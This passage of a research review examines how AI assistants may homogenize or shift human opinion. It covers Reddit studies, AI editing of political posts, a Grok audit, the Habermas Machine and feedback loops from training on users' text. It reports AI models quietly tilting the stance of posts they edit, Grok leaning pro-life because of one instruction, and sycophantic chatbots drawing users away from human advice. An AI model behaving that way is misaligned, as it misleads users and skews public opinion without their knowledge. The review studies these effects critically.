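Two other comparisons include human writing. *Does AI Homogenize Student Thinking?* (2026) describes an analysis of 2,200 college admissions essays in which each additional human essay contributed more new ideas than each additional GPT-4 essay. In *AI-human hybrid conversations*, Chakraborty, You and Banerjee (2026) had GPT-5.2 continue 120 Reddit discussions and compared its comments with people's comments on the same posts. The average similarity was 0.541 for the AI comments and 0.225 for the human ones.

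The AI comments were more than twice as long as the human ones, but length can't explain all of the difference in similarity. When the researchers had the model write as a range of invented characters, its comments shrank to about human length, but their similarity was still 0.458, and they were much less varied than the comments people wrote.

### From the model's text to the user's thinking

Narrow answers from a model don't necessarily narrow its users' thinking, but Sourati, Ziabari and Dehghani (2025) argue that they could. Their review, *The Homogenizing Effect of Large Language Models on Human Expression and Thought*, published in a journal in March 2026, covers language, perspective and styles of reasoning. Models learn to predict likely words, which favors common phrases and viewpoints over rare ones, and training on human ratings tends to reduce variety further. The researchers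 worry that people who keep seeing the same suggestions will adopt them as their own.

People who never use a chatbot could also be affected. In Grimmett's *AI may be making us think and write more alike*, Sourati says that if everyone around a person wrote and reasoned in a certain way, that person would face pressure to do the same to seem credible.

Most of the evidence in the review concerns text that models wrote or helped to write. To find out whether users' thinking has changed, researchers would have to ask people for their reasons some weeks later, without the assistant. The story and petition studies didn't do this. If people stop using the AI's phrases as soon as they write without it, its effect on later conversations will be much smaller than its effect on petitions.

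Online discussion gives a rough idea of the overall effect. Liu (2026), in *Asymmetric Discourse Homogenization on Reddit Was a Text-Length Artifact*, explains why a finding Liu reported in August 2026 did not hold up. The finding was that conservatives on Reddit, but not progressives, had begun to write more alike after ChatGPT's release. Conservatives' comments had shrunk from about 109 words in 2019 to 61 in 2022 and then stopped shrinking, and the similarity measure had picked up that change in length.

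Liu then reanalysed all six million comments, comparing only comments of similar length. The estimated jump in similarity among conservatives fell to 0.13 standard deviations (95% confidence interval −0.21 to 0.48). Individual authors' comments did not become more typical of their group either. These results don't support the idea that AI had already made ordinary political discussion uniform, though the study could easily have missed a small effect, especially if few of these authors used ChatGPT.

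Left-wing and right-wing comments became more alike between 2019 and 2022, before ChatGPT was released. Someone comparing only 2019 with 2025 could have wrongly attributed this change to AI.

### Political comments after ChatGPT's release

In *Large Language Models Polarize Ideologically but Moderate Affectively in Online Political Discourse* (2026), Wang, Anbudurai and colleagues reached a very different conclusion about Reddit's largest political forum. They analysed 6.9 million posts and comments from the three months before and after ChatGPT's release on November 30, 2022, and from the same months a year earlier. They measured political slant by looking for terms that one party used more than the other in Congress, such as "death tax", a Republican term for the estate tax. Scores run from −1 (liberal) to +1 (conservative).

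The change in liberal authors' scores after ChatGPT's release was 0.0030 lower than the previous year's change, and the change in conservative authors' scores was 0.0026 higher. Wang and colleagues conclude that ChatGPT polarized the discussion, but scores hardly changed in the ChatGPT year. The table, calculated from their published regression, shows each group's score relative to autumn 2021.

| Period | Liberal authors | Conservative authors |
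|---|---|---|
| September–November 2021 | 0 | 0 |
| December 2021–February 2022 | +0.0029 | −0.0029 |
| September–November 2022 | +0.0043 | −0.0020 |
| December 2022–February 2023, after the release | +0.0042 | −0.0023 |

The large change came a year before ChatGPT's release, when both groups moved toward the middle. The apparent polarization arises because the groups did not make a similar move the following winter.

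Regression to the mean could explain this. The researchers sorted authors into liberals and conservatives by their comments from June to November 2021, which includes the first period in the table. Some authors would have counted as liberal only because they happened to use a few liberal terms that autumn. Their later comments would look more moderate even if their views stayed the same. This shift would have been complete by autumn 2022, which would explain why there was no second move toward the middle.

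The estimated effect was also about four times larger among people who rarely commented. Wang and colleagues attribute this to greater use of ChatGPT, but reversion to the mean would also produce it, because a score based on a few comments is less reliable. In one check, they moved the release date a year earlier and found no polarization. That doesn't rule out reversion to the mean, which would look like falling polarization at that date. Sorting people by their comments from before September 2021 would be a better test.

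Even without this problem, the study couldn't isolate ChatGPT's effect. Unlike on Change.org, everyone on the forum gained access at once, so there was no comparison group. A midterm election also took place three weeks before the release. The same doubts about cause apply to the fall in hostile language that Wang and colleagues report, although that finding isn't affected by the problem with sorting authors by slant.

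Their analysis of individual replies is more relevant to wording. Comments that a detector classified as AI-generated matched the slant of the post they answered more closely than human replies did, whatever the author's usual politics. This could be sycophancy, or ChatGPT may have reused the post's vocabulary, as it did in the WildChat conversations. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that detectors make mistakes. If the pattern is real, AI replies make the wording within a thread more uniform without making the forum as a whole agree.

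### AI that adds what a group has missed

An AI can also broaden a discussion if it is given what people have already said. In *LLM-Based Bot Broadens the Range of Arguments in Online Discussions* (Vuk, Sarasua and Gilardi, 2025), groups of four or five people chatted for ten minutes about whether to use AI in healthcare. The researchers had compiled a list of arguments from a survey of 66 experts. After two, five and eight minutes, a bot compared the conversation with the list, picked a missing argument at random and posted it, beginning with "Have you considered".

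In the first experiment, with 1,786 people, participants in groups with the bot raised or responded to an average of 16.2 different arguments, compared with 14.7 in groups without it. In the second, with 2,611 people, the average was 15.4 without the bot and 16.2 to 17.4 with it, depending on how the researchers labeled it. The bot worked most reliably when labeled a moderator, and saying that it was an AI made no detectable difference.

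The gain was smaller than the three arguments the bot posted, so people may have responded to some of its suggestions without coming up with new arguments of their own. They also didn't feel that the discussion represented more perspectives, and in most versions of the second experiment they rated it as less representative than people in groups without the bot did. Because every bot used the same list, widespread use could make groups more alike even as each heard more arguments.

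In November 2026, Chakraborty and colleagues tested AI participants that had no such list. They assigned 221 students to nine online discussions about Thanksgiving memories and traditions. In six of them, AI agents joined in after every second human comment. The average similarity among the human posts was 0.40 without AI and 0.30 to 0.31 with it. Students in the human-only discussions kept returning to football and dinners with friends, while students in the discussions with AI also brought up games, movies and other holidays.

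This is promising but weak evidence. Each version had only three discussions, and one early post about football can influence everything that follows. People also have different Thanksgiving memories to share, which is less true of a topic like tax policy. Still, the result shows that people can write varied comments even when the AI text they see is narrow. More than half of the AI comments included a question, and people asked about their own holiday can give answers that nobody else could.

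These experiments compared group discussions with and without an AI, so the AI's comments added to what people contributed themselves. On Change.org, by contrast, the tool's draft often replaced text the petitioner would otherwise have written. The bots in the experiments could also respond to what the group had already said. An assistant in a private conversation usually has no record of which arguments its other users have heard, so it may give everyone the most typical ones.

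The assistant could do better without knowing this. In the example with 20 arguments, adding the same argument to everyone's three raised the number of different arguments in the group from 11.1 to 11.6. If the assistant instead gave each person a random argument they didn't already know, the number would rise to 13.4. But some users would then hear a weaker argument than the one the assistant would normally give them.

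## When users of the same assistant also talk to each other

People who use the same assistant also talk to each other, and the assistant can affect those conversations. It may rewrite a post before anyone else reads it, explain a stranger's post to thousands of readers, or help someone prepare for an argument with a colleague. In these ways, it can influence people who never use it.

### A tilt in edited posts

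For more than two years, LinkedIn offered a tool to improve users' posts, but it dropped the feature in 2026. Tsirtsis and colleagues tested whether this kind of editing changes the opinion in a post. They gave nine language models human-written tweets and arguments on 13 contested topics, such as gun control, nuclear energy and abortion, and asked for social media posts that kept the writer's voice and meaning. The researchers scored each text from 0 (against) to 1 (in favor) by comparing its embedding with those of texts that people had labeled by stance.

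The edits still shifted the stance of the posts. Gemma 3 12B, a small model from Google, made tweets more favorable on every topic except atheism. It did this for feminism and abortion, but also for both Hillary Clinton and Donald Trump, so part of the shift may come from a general tendency to sound positive about whatever the post discusses.

A model's stated opinions only moderately predict how it edits (correlation 0.41). On atheism, the models expressed a favorable opinion when asked directly but tended to make people's posts less favorable. Auditors who only ask a chatbot for its opinions could therefore get even the direction of its edits wrong.

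### The assistant as an invisible neighbor

To work out what happens when many people read edited posts, Tsirtsis and colleagues extended the Friedkin-Johnsen rule so that people hear each other's opinions only after an AI has processed them:

xᵢ(t+1) = λxᵢ(0) + (1 − λ) Σⱼ Wᵢⱼ f(xⱼ(t)).

Here f is the straight-line reply from before, f(x) = mx + (1 − m)ν, applied to what other people write instead of to the user's own question. Substituting it in splits the rule into three parts:

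xᵢ(t+1) = λxᵢ(0) + (1 − λ)m Σⱼ Wᵢⱼ xⱼ(t) + (1 − λ)(1 − m)ν.

The first part is the person's starting opinion and the second is their peers' opinions. The third is the same for everyone, as though each person had one extra contact who always held the opinion ν. Tsirtsis and colleagues call this contact an "invisible neighbor". It is invisible because people think they are reading only their friends.

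Suppose λ is 0.3, m is 0.8, the AI's neutral point ν is 70 and the public's average opinion is 50. People then give 30% weight to their starting opinion, 56% to their peers and 14% to the invisible neighbor. If the AI edited everyone's starting opinion once, the average expressed opinion would rise by (1 − m)(ν − 50) = 0.2 × 20 = 4 points, which is the AI's one-off bias (0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1).

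People don't read edited posts only once, however. If everyone has the same λ and the same total influence, the average opinion eventually shifts by

(1 − λ) / [λ + (1 − λ)(1 − m)] × one-off bias.

With these numbers, the multiplier is 0.7/0.44, or about 1.59, so the average rises by 6.4 points instead of 4. The average reaches 52.8 after one round, 54.4 after two and 56.0 after five, close to its final value of 56.4.

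At this slope, the multiplier falls below 1 once people give more than about 44% of the weight to their starting opinion. With λ at 0.5, the average would rise by only 3.3 points.

A large multiplier can also accompany a small shift. If λ is 0.1 and the AI barely changes the posts (m = 0.99), the multiplier is 8.3, but the one-off bias is 0.2 points and the final shift is 1.7. With m at 0.8, the multiplier is 3.2, but the average rises by 13 points.

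### What the network adds

Tsirtsis and colleagues describe this growth as amplification through the social network. One way to check this is to remove the network by changing W, the part of the rule that lists how much weight each person gives to everyone else. If W is set to the identity matrix, which has ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, each person hears only their own view after the AI has processed it.

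The identity matrix makes the example describe people who repeatedly consult an assistant in private, stay partly anchored to their starting opinions, and never talk to each other. With m at 0.8 and ν at 70, a person at 30 hears a view at 38, which is where they would end up after moving a fifth of the way toward an assistant that tells everyone 70.

The table shows where the two camps at 30 and 70 settle with and without the AI, and with and without peers.

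| What people hear | Lower camp | Upper camp | Average | Share of original spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only themselves, no AI | 30 | 70 | 50 | 100% |
| Only themselves, through the AI | 42.7 | 70 | 56.4 | 68% |
| Everyone equally, no AI | 44 | 56 | 50 | 30% |
| Everyone equally, through the AI | 50.4 | 62.4 | 56.4 | 30% |

The average rises by 6.4 points whether or not people hear each other. When everyone has equal total influence, combining peers' opinions leaves the average unchanged, so W does not affect the result. The increase from 4 to 6.4 points comes entirely from repetition.

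Peers do affect the spread of opinion. When everyone mixes evenly, the standard deviation falls to 30% of its original value with or without the AI, because everyone hears the same average whether or not the AI has shifted it. Without peers, the AI narrows the spread only to 68%. If people talked only within their own camp, the camps would end up exactly where they do without peers.

In this symmetric case, repeated exposure to the AI moves the average opinion, and contact with people who disagree narrows the spread. In practice, a network could still affect the average, because friends' posts bring people back to AI-edited text every day.

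When some people have more influence than others, the network can change the average opinion directly. If everyone listens only to the lower camp, the average settles at 36 without the AI and 48.7 with it, a shift of 12.7 points. If everyone listens only to the upper camp, whose opinion already matches the AI's neutral point, the AI has no effect. The same edits can therefore shift the average by twice as much as in the symmetric case, or not at all, depending on how far the influential people's opinions are from the AI's neutral point.

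Tsirtsis and colleagues also simulated a network of about 80,000 Twitter users and 1.7 million follower links. They estimated f from Gemma's edits instead of assuming a straight line, and let only some users adopt the AI. When 60% adopted it, average opinion on abortion shifted by up to 8.9 times the one-off bias. The shift was largest when the public was almost evenly split and the AI favored the slightly smaller side.

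The 8.9 figure is the largest ratio across many settings, so it isn't a typical effect. In the symmetric straight-line case, a multiplier that high would require people to give their starting opinions less than about 10% of the weight. Influence on Twitter is very unequal, so the network itself may account for some of the high ratio, but separating the two would require a simulation with the identity matrix.

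The simulations also assume that people average their contacts' edited posts as the rule predicts. Nobody has yet measured this amplification on a real platform, which Tsirtsis and colleagues name as the next step. Their model also leaves out any effect on the writer, though the experiments with biased writing suggestions found one.

### One line in Grok's instructions

On X, readers can press an "Explain this post" button to get context from Grok. The company publishes Grok's instructions for this feature, so Tsirtsis and colleagues could reproduce it. They ran it five times on each of 78 posts about abortion, half pro-choice and half pro-life. Grok returned three claims each time, and another language model, GPT-5.4, classified all 1,170 claims.

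Grok supported pro-life posts more often than pro-choice ones, by an estimated 24 percentage points (95% interval 9 to 38). When a post was pro-choice, 35% of Grok's claims supported it and 10% opposed it, while for pro-life posts most claims were supportive and 4% were opposed.

If pro-choice posts and claims count as 0, neutral claims as 50, and pro-life posts and claims as 100, Grok's average claim is at about 38 for pro-choice posts and 78 for pro-life ones. This gives a slope of roughly 0.4 and a neutral point a little above 62. Grok adapts to the post, but it also leans pro-life. A reader who relied on its explanations would see both kinds of post as more moderate than they were, especially the pro-choice ones.

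The researchers then removed the four guidelines in the instructions one at a time. Only one clearly caused the lean: "Provide truthful and based insights, challenging mainstream narratives". Without it, Grok's treatment of the two sides did not differ significantly. This single sentence from a platform shifted the neutral point on abortion even though it doesn't mention the issue, and whoever wrote it may not have had abortion in mind.

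The audit covered one topic and used posts from 2016, so the lean could differ on other issues or newer posts. Tsirtsis and colleagues also argue that European Union law probably permits this kind of slant. The EU's strictest rules for AI in elections apply to systems whose intended purpose is to influence voting, and slanted context is usually neither illegal nor false.

### An AI that writes the group's statement

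An AI can also stand between people with their knowledge and help them agree. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, built a mediator called the Habermas Machine, after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. Groups of about five people in the UK used it to discuss questions such as whether to lower the voting age to 16:

1. Each person privately wrote a short paragraph giving their opinion and reasons.
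2. One language model drafted many possible group statements. A second predicted how each member would rank the drafts, and the system used these predictions to run a simulated ranked-choice election.
3. The members ranked the statements the system gave them, then privately wrote criticisms of the winner.
4. The system revised the statement in light of the criticisms, and the members voted again.

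In a separate comparison, people preferred the system's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time. The mediators were participants who had some training and were promised a bonus, so the result doesn't show that the system can do better than a professional mediator.

Its effect on division is more relevant here. Tessler and colleagues measured agreement as the gap between the shares of a group on each side of a question, so a four-to-one split scores 60 points. Agreement rose by about 8 points on average. In the first set of groups, the proportion of unanimous groups rose from 22.8% to 38.6%.

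Another 372 people read and rated each other's opinions without any group statement, and their agreement didn't change. If people simply averaged what they heard, exposure alone should have brought them closer together. However, the measure records only which side people are on, so it would miss people who moved closer without changing sides. The convergence also may not be due entirely to the AI, because opinions converged in a similar way when a human mediator's statement won the contest.

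With the Habermas Machine, unlike the invisible neighbor, the members' views largely set the neutral point, as they do in an open discussion. Tessler and colleagues placed each text on a line from disagreement to agreement, and 96% of the group statements fell within the range of the members' own opinions. Minorities made up 29% of the members on average and had a weight of 29% in the first statement. After members criticized that statement, the minority's weight rose to 36%. Even so, members' opinions moved toward the majority more often than toward the minority.

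A mediator that follows each group could still push many groups in the same direction. In a virtual citizens' assembly, a representative sample of 200 people from the UK discussed the same nine questions in small groups. Opinion shifted consistently across groups on five of the questions. Support for reducing the prison population rose from 60% to 75%, and support for making it easier for asylum seekers to enter the country rose from 39% to 51%, but opinion on Brexit didn't change.

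Unlike a Deliberative Poll, the assembly had no expert panels, so these shifts must have come from what the members wrote, what they already knew or how the AI combined their contributions. Tessler and colleagues checked whether groups moved further when the statements leaned further from the group's middle opinion, and found no significant link (p = 0.152). That makes a large bias unlikely, but it doesn't exclude a small one that every group shared.

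Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026) later pointed out, in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, that the simulated election makes one source of influence easy to inspect: the rule for combining votes. A designer can change this rule to give the minority more or less weight. Somebody still has to choose the rule, but it is more transparent than a line about "mainstream narratives".

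They also hope that such systems could mediate among very large groups. But *Habermolt* (2026) points out that people would still have to read, write and return as the discussion continued, and proposes delegating that work to AI representatives. If those representatives all ran on the same model, they could all make the same error.

Others doubt that agreement is the right goal. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) describes Volpe's objection that Habermas himself did not think deliberation should be organized to produce consensus. Tessler and colleagues reply that a group statement can record a disagreement, and that people may endorse it because they consider it a fair account of the discussion. Training a system to maximize endorsement will still push it somewhat toward leaving out whatever members would dislike reading.

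### Writing help that changes who talks to whom

The invisible-neighbor model keeps the network fixed, but people choose whom to talk to, and AI may affect that choice without changing anyone's opinion. In *AI-Mediated Communication Reshapes Social Structure in Opinion-Diverse Groups*, Huq, Claggett and Shirado (2025) put 557 people into 60 online sessions to discuss controversial political topics. Each session had four rounds, in which people talked in groups of two to four for three minutes, then decided whether to stay, join another group or start a new one.

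In a third of the sessions, people wrote all their own messages. In another third, which had "individual assistance", GPT-4o suggested messages that helped them express their own view. In the rest, which had "relational assistance", its suggestions also took the other group members' views into account. Users could send a suggestion with one click, and they sent 96% of the ones they used without editing them. About 45% of messages came from the AI in sessions with individual assistance, and 37% in sessions with relational assistance.

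Huq and colleagues measured how much people sorted into groups by opinion, on a scale from −1 to 1 where higher values mean more sorting. With relational assistance, sorting fell by 0.135, significantly more than in sessions without AI (p = 0.004). People ended up in more mixed groups, apparently because their messages were warmer. Even the messages they wrote themselves were more positive than those of people without an assistant.

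Individual assistance didn't significantly change this measure (p = 0.608), though the average opinions of different groups moved further apart than they did without AI. The evidence that individual assistance divides people is therefore weaker than the evidence that relational assistance mixes them.

People changed their minds in only 6.4% of cases, so the experiment shows an effect on W and almost none on opinions. In the earlier example, camps that mixed evenly kept 30% of their original spread, while camps that talked only among themselves kept 68% with the AI and 100% without it. An assistant that led people into more mixed company could therefore bring opinions closer over time without making any political arguments. But the sessions lasted only four short rounds, and switching between groups of strangers is much easier than changing friends.

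People who used the AI's suggested messages more also sent more messages, especially with individual assistance (a correlation of 0.54, compared with 0.39 for relational assistance). If sending more messages brings more influence, heavy users would have a larger effect on the population's average opinion, and so would any slant in the text they send.

### Networks of people and AI

On some platforms, AI programs post alongside people. *An Experimental Method to Study Opinion Diffusion in Human-AI Hybrid Societies* (Gaubert, Devaux and colleagues, 2026) compared networks of people, networks of AI participants and networks with equal numbers of both. Each network was a five-by-five grid, and each position began with a statement for or against the claim that red meat causes cancer and cardiovascular disease. A participant saw the statements at neighboring positions, chose the one the group would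 most likely agree with and rewrote it. The researchers repeated this for eight rounds, with new people each time. The AI participants were instances of Grok 4 Fast.

They coded each statement as −1, 0 or 1 and used the variance as their measure of polarization.

| Network | Number of runs | Final variance |
|---|---|---|
| People only | 1 | 0.45 |
| AI only | 21 | 0.36 on average |
| Half people, half AI | 1 | 0.20 |

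The mixed network ended with the least variance, but this result is very preliminary. The 95% interval for the AI-only average is 0.22 to 0.49, which implies that individual runs typically differed from the average by about 0.3. If networks with people vary as much, a gap of 0.25 between two single runs could easily be due to chance.

The instructions also encouraged agreement by requiring participants to predict what the group would accept. When Gaubert and colleagues asked AI participants for their own opinion instead, the final variance averaged 0.57 rather than 0.36, a larger change than the difference between the people-only and AI-only networks. In the mixed network, statements denying the claim about red meat disappeared, so low variance can mean either that a group has found a compromise or that one side's view has disappeared.

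### Preparing for a discussion with a chatbot

People may also consult an assistant in private and then take what they heard into a discussion. *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots*, which found that an opposing chatbot shifted opinions but lost people's trust, examined this sequence with 83 participants. They first discussed whether economic growth helps the environment for about five minutes with a version of GPT-3.5 that presented both sides, opposed their view or agreed with it. They then discussed the same topic with a research assistant, who followed a script that began with disagreement and worked toward consensus.

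| Chatbot | Changed position after the chatbot | Later turns in which the person agreed with their human partner |
|---|---|---|
| Both sides | 31% | 39% |
| Opposing | 59% | 31% |
| Agreeing | 33% | 49% |

Even among people whose chatbot had only agreed with them, a third changed position. Many of these opinions therefore can't have been very firm to begin with.

The last column points to a possible downside. People who had talked to the agreeing chatbot expressed agreement with their human partner more often than people who had talked to the opposing one. *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots* suggests that they copied the chatbot's manner. If so, a sycophantic assistant might make people more pleasant to argue with, even if it doesn't change their views. The statistical test treated 502 exchanges as independent although they came from only 83 people,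 which makes the difference look more certain than it is. Everyone also talked to the same partner, who read from the same script, so the experiment couldn't show how two people would affect each other after each had just talked to a chatbot.

Li, Qian and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger experiment with discussions between real participants, reported in *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection*. They assigned 1,173 Americans to 391 groups of three to discuss Medicaid work requirements, facial recognition by police or federal funding for public broadcasting. Before the discussion, some participants spent seven minutes with a chatbot that asked what they thought, what they really knew and how an opponent might reason. Others answered similar questions in writing, and the rest watched an unrelated video.

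The chatbot improved the discussions that followed. On an index of justified claims and respect for counterarguments, groups that had used the chatbot scored 0.31 standard deviations higher than groups that had watched the video. The benefit came from groups whose members disagreed. Writing alone produced no detectable improvement, and it left people's positions slightly more extreme than the video did (p = 0.041).

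The same model, Gemma 4 31B, both guided people's reflection and scored their discussions, so it may have given higher scores to anyone who picked up its way of arguing. The researchers checked a sample of 108 messages by hand and compared the scores with another model's, which reduces this concern but doesn't remove it.

Opinions changed by almost the same amount in every condition. The table gives the average change, in either direction, on a seven-point scale.

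| Before the discussion | Change during preparation | Change from start to finish |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot | 0.42 | 0.73 |
| Written questions | 0.30 | 0.76 |
| Unrelated video | 0.24 | 0.79 |

People who had used the chatbot reconsidered earlier and then moved less during the discussion. A researcher who measured opinions only after the chatbot, as in most chatbot experiments, would have credited it with a change that talking to two strangers would have produced anyway. The average direction of change didn't differ between conditions either, as one would hope of a chatbot instructed to stay neutral. An ordinary assistant that answers questions instead of asking them could well have a different effect.

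Discussion also narrowed the distance between the most extreme members of a group, by 0.56 points after the chatbot, 0.45 after writing and 0.37 after the video. Li and colleagues suggest that the chatbot prepares people to find deeper consensus. But the difference of 0.19 between the chatbot and video groups is only about one standard error, judging by the uncertainty they report for the video groups. The evidence that discussion narrowed the distance in every condition is much stronger than the evidence that AI narrowed it further.

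### Whether assistants replace conversations with people

In all of these experiments, researchers arranged for people to talk to each other. Outside an experiment, someone who has talked a problem through with an assistant may feel no need to raise it with a friend. There is some evidence of this for personal problems from one of the studies by Ibrahim and colleagues, in which 592 people discussed a personal situation with either a sycophantic or a neutral AI. Those who had talked to the sycophantic AI felt more strongly that they had discussed the situation enough (by 0.26 standard deviations) than those who had talked to the neutral one. They also expected to need more effort to make someone close to them understand.

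Ibrahim and colleagues then followed 1,364 people for three weeks. By the end, people with a sycophantic AI were nearly as inclined to seek personal advice from it as from friends and family. They were slightly less satisfied with their social lives than people with a neutral AI (5.51 versus 5.70 on a seven-point scale), but spent no less time with others. These comparisons isolate the effect of sycophancy, so they don't show how using an assistant at all affects human contact.

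A 28-day trial with OpenAI offers some evidence on that. Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, report that 981 people talked to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. The share who would choose an AI to discuss personal issues rose from 25.4% to 31.9%, while the share who would choose a human fell from 82.1% to 76.5%. (People could choose both.)

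The trial had no group that went without ChatGPT, so the overall change could have other causes. The next comparison is more reliable because the researchers randomly assigned people to different kinds of conversation.

| Daily conversations | Would choose an AI | Would choose a human |
|---|---|---|
| Personal topics | +11.6 points | −10.3 points |
| Any topic | +9.5 points | −5.4 points |
| Non-personal topics | −1.2 points | −1.5 points |

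Preferences shifted only when people could talk about personal matters. Asking ChatGPT how a ballot measure would work may be closer to the last row, and so do little to draw people away from each other. Talking to it about a family quarrel over politics may be closer to the first row. Neither trial recorded whom people talk to about politics, and Shi and colleagues measured what people said they would choose rather than what they did. In one survey, about four times as many voters expected to discuss candidates with people they know as to ask a chatbot, which suggests that chatbots are still far from replacing political talk between people.

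If it did happen, its effect on opinion would depend on the assistant's reply slope. In the earlier example of camps that mix evenly through an AI, people give 70% of the weight to their peers' edited posts. If half of that weight moves to private conversations with an assistant that tells everyone 70, the average settles at 61.7 instead of 56.4, and the gap between the camps stays at 12 points. If the assistant mirrors each user instead, the average settles at 53.8 because people read fewer edited posts, and the gap grows to 18.5 points because they hear their own opinions in place of other people's.

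## Assistants that learn from the people they advise

So far, this report has assumed that an assistant's neutral point comes from outside the population. But developers train assistants on what people write, and many people now write after consulting an assistant. If that text enters the next round of training, the assistant learns partly from opinions it helped to form. Acemoglu and colleagues, whose model supplied the earlier rule for a source with a fixed position, worked out when this loop makes the public's beliefs more accurate and when it makes them less accurate.

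### How the model works

The model has five parts:

1. Each person starts with one private signal about an unknown quantity, which is the truth plus an independent error. Nobody receives any outside information after that.
2. People repeatedly average their peers' beliefs and give a weight βᵢ to the assistant, as in the earlier rule, but the assistant's position, a(t), can now change.
3. The assistant's training data is a weighted average of everyone's current beliefs, m(t) = Σᵢ αᵢ xᵢ(t). The training weight αᵢ is person i's share of the data, which is larger for people who post more.
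4. The assistant's position moves toward that average: a(t+1) = ρ a(t) + (1 − ρ) m(t). If ρ is low, the assistant refreshes quickly. If ρ is near 1, it mostly keeps its old position.
5. Everyone eventually agrees. The learning gap is the distance between that consensus and the simple average of the original signals.

The assistant first trains on people's original signals, before they have influenced one another. This turns out to matter a lot.

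### Two groups of unequal size

Suppose two thirds of a population belong to a majority whose signals average 60, and one third to a minority whose signals average 30. The simple average is 50. Suppose also that any two people are four times as likely to be in contact if they belong to the same group. Majority members then give 8/9 of their weight to their own group, and minority members give 2/3 to theirs. Without an assistant, the population settles at 52.5, because the majority has 75% of the influence.

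The next case adds an assistant that everyone gives a weight of 0.2 and that replaces 80% of its position at each refresh. The table shows the consensus for different training weights and degrees of separation. A perfect result would be 50.

| Contact within groups, relative to across them | No assistant | Majority is 67% of training data | Majority is 90% | Majority is 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
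| Equally likely | 50.0 | 50.0 | 51.4 | 48.4 |
| 4 times as likely | 52.5 | 51.6 | 54.1 | 48.7 |
| 100 times as likely | 53.9 | 50.4 | 56.7 | 43.1 |

In the middle row, the consensus always moves 36% of the way from 52.5 toward the assistant's first training average, which is 50, 57 or 42 depending on the weights. In the bottom row, it moves 91% of the way. When groups hardly talk to each other, the assistant is almost their only link, so its training weights largely determine where they end up.

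The table matches two of the general results. Acemoglu and colleagues prove that if the majority's share of the training data is large enough (above 80% when the majority is twice the minority's size), the assistant always increases the learning gap, and the gap grows as the groups separate. Giving the minority more than half of the training weight can help or harm. If people rely only a little on an assistant trained this way, it overcorrects when the groups mix freely, helps at some moderate levels of separation and harms again when they barely mix.

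The example departs from the model because its errors are not independent. If they were, two large groups would both average close to the truth, and the weight each received would hardly matter. The weights matter when the groups start with different average beliefs, perhaps because they read different newspapers. But then the simple average may not be the best estimate. If the minority is right, an assistant that gives it extra weight does more good than the learning gap suggests.

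### Why fast updating is fragile

Developers don't know exactly how separated groups are or how much each relies on the assistant, so Acemoglu and colleagues look for training weights that reduce the learning gap across a wide range of these conditions. In their main theorem, they prove that a range of such weights exists if the assistant updates slowly enough, but not if it updates too quickly.

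A case of unequal reliance shows why. The training data are still proportional to group size, but minority members give the assistant a weight of 0.5 and majority members only 0.05. With the fast assistant, the consensus is 52.9, worse than the 52.5 reached without an assistant, because minority members listen less to each other and more to a source that mostly repeats the majority's views. If the assistant replaces only 5% of its position at each refresh, the consensus is 50.9, because its position still reflects what people believed before they influenced each other.

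This test is demanding because the weights must help at every level of reliance between 0 and 1. When one group is twice the size of the other, the proof covers groups whose members are more than 40 times as likely to have contact within their group as outside it. A fast assistant could fail the test and still help in most real populations. Slow updating also doesn't protect against bad weights. With equal reliance and a majority share of 90%, the slow assistant produces a consensus of 56.3, compared with 54.1 for the fast one.

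### One global assistant or several local ones

People often know most about matters close to them. In a second version of the model, the majority has information about one topic and the minority about another. People start at 0 on the topic they know nothing about. A local assistant trains only on the informed group, and that group relies on it more than the other group does. A global assistant uses the same training weights for both topics.

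The two groups are the same as before, and the truth on each topic is 100. Each group gives the local assistant for its own topic a weight of 0.3 and the other local assistant 0.1, while everyone gives the global assistant 0.2.

| Assistants | Majority's topic | Minority's topic |
|---|---|---|
| None | 75 | 25 |
| One global, proportional data | 72 | 28 |
| Two local | 85 | 49 |

Acemoglu and colleagues prove that local assistants always improve learning on both topics, and that replacing them with a global assistant worsens learning on at least one. This happens because a global assistant uses a single set of weights to divide 100% of the influence between the groups. Its results on the two topics always add up to 100, so any gain on one comes with an equal loss on the other.

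The harm comes from weighting people's views the same way on every topic, not from the assistant's size. A large assistant that relied on nurses for questions about hospitals and on farmers for questions about soil would behave like a set of local assistants. It is unclear how far current assistants do this. The case for local assistants is weaker for political values, because no group is better informed than the others, and a local assistant trained on one camp could repeat that camp's opinions.

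### When the same evidence counts twice

*The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) argues that the loop can fix a false belief in place even if people keep receiving new evidence. In the paper's model, each user makes a new, noisy measurement of some quantity at every step and reports their overall belief to the assistant, which combines the reports and sends back the result. Users treat the combined result as independent evidence, although it includes what they said earlier, so they count their own evidence twice. They then report their inflated confidence to the assistant, which passes it on to everyone.

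Each round trip between the users and the assistant multiplies the weight of old evidence by N × c × d, where N is the number of users, c is the assistant's trust in each user, and d is each user's trust in the assistant. A trust of 0.2 means treating a belief as a fifth as certain as reported. With 100 users and a trust of 0.05 in both directions, the factor is 0.25, so repeated evidence loses weight with each trip and beliefs converge to the truth. With a trust of 0.2 in both directions, the factor is 4. The weight of old evidence then grows exponentially, while new evidence arrives at a steady rate and soon has almost no influence. Qiu and colleagues prove that when the factor is above 1, the population has no chance of converging to the truth.

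With a billion users, even tiny amounts of trust would cross the threshold if the assistant treated their reports as a billion separate pieces of evidence. If it instead gave all the reports together the weight of one typical report, c would be 1/N and the factor would be d, so lock-in would require people to trust the assistant more than themselves. Qiu and colleagues make the related point that people tend to trust each opinion less as the group gets larger.

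They also simulated the loop with 100 copies of GPT-4.1 Nano playing users and another playing the assistant. The users' views came from a Reddit debating forum and covered four subjects, such as whether population decline is good for future generations. In every simulation, opinions converged near one end of the scale, at about 0.1 or 0.9. Averaging can't explain this, because it would have left opinions somewhere in the middle. The model's own opinions may have pulled the users toward one end. The researchers told the simulated users how much to trust the assistant, so the simulation is weak evidence about people.

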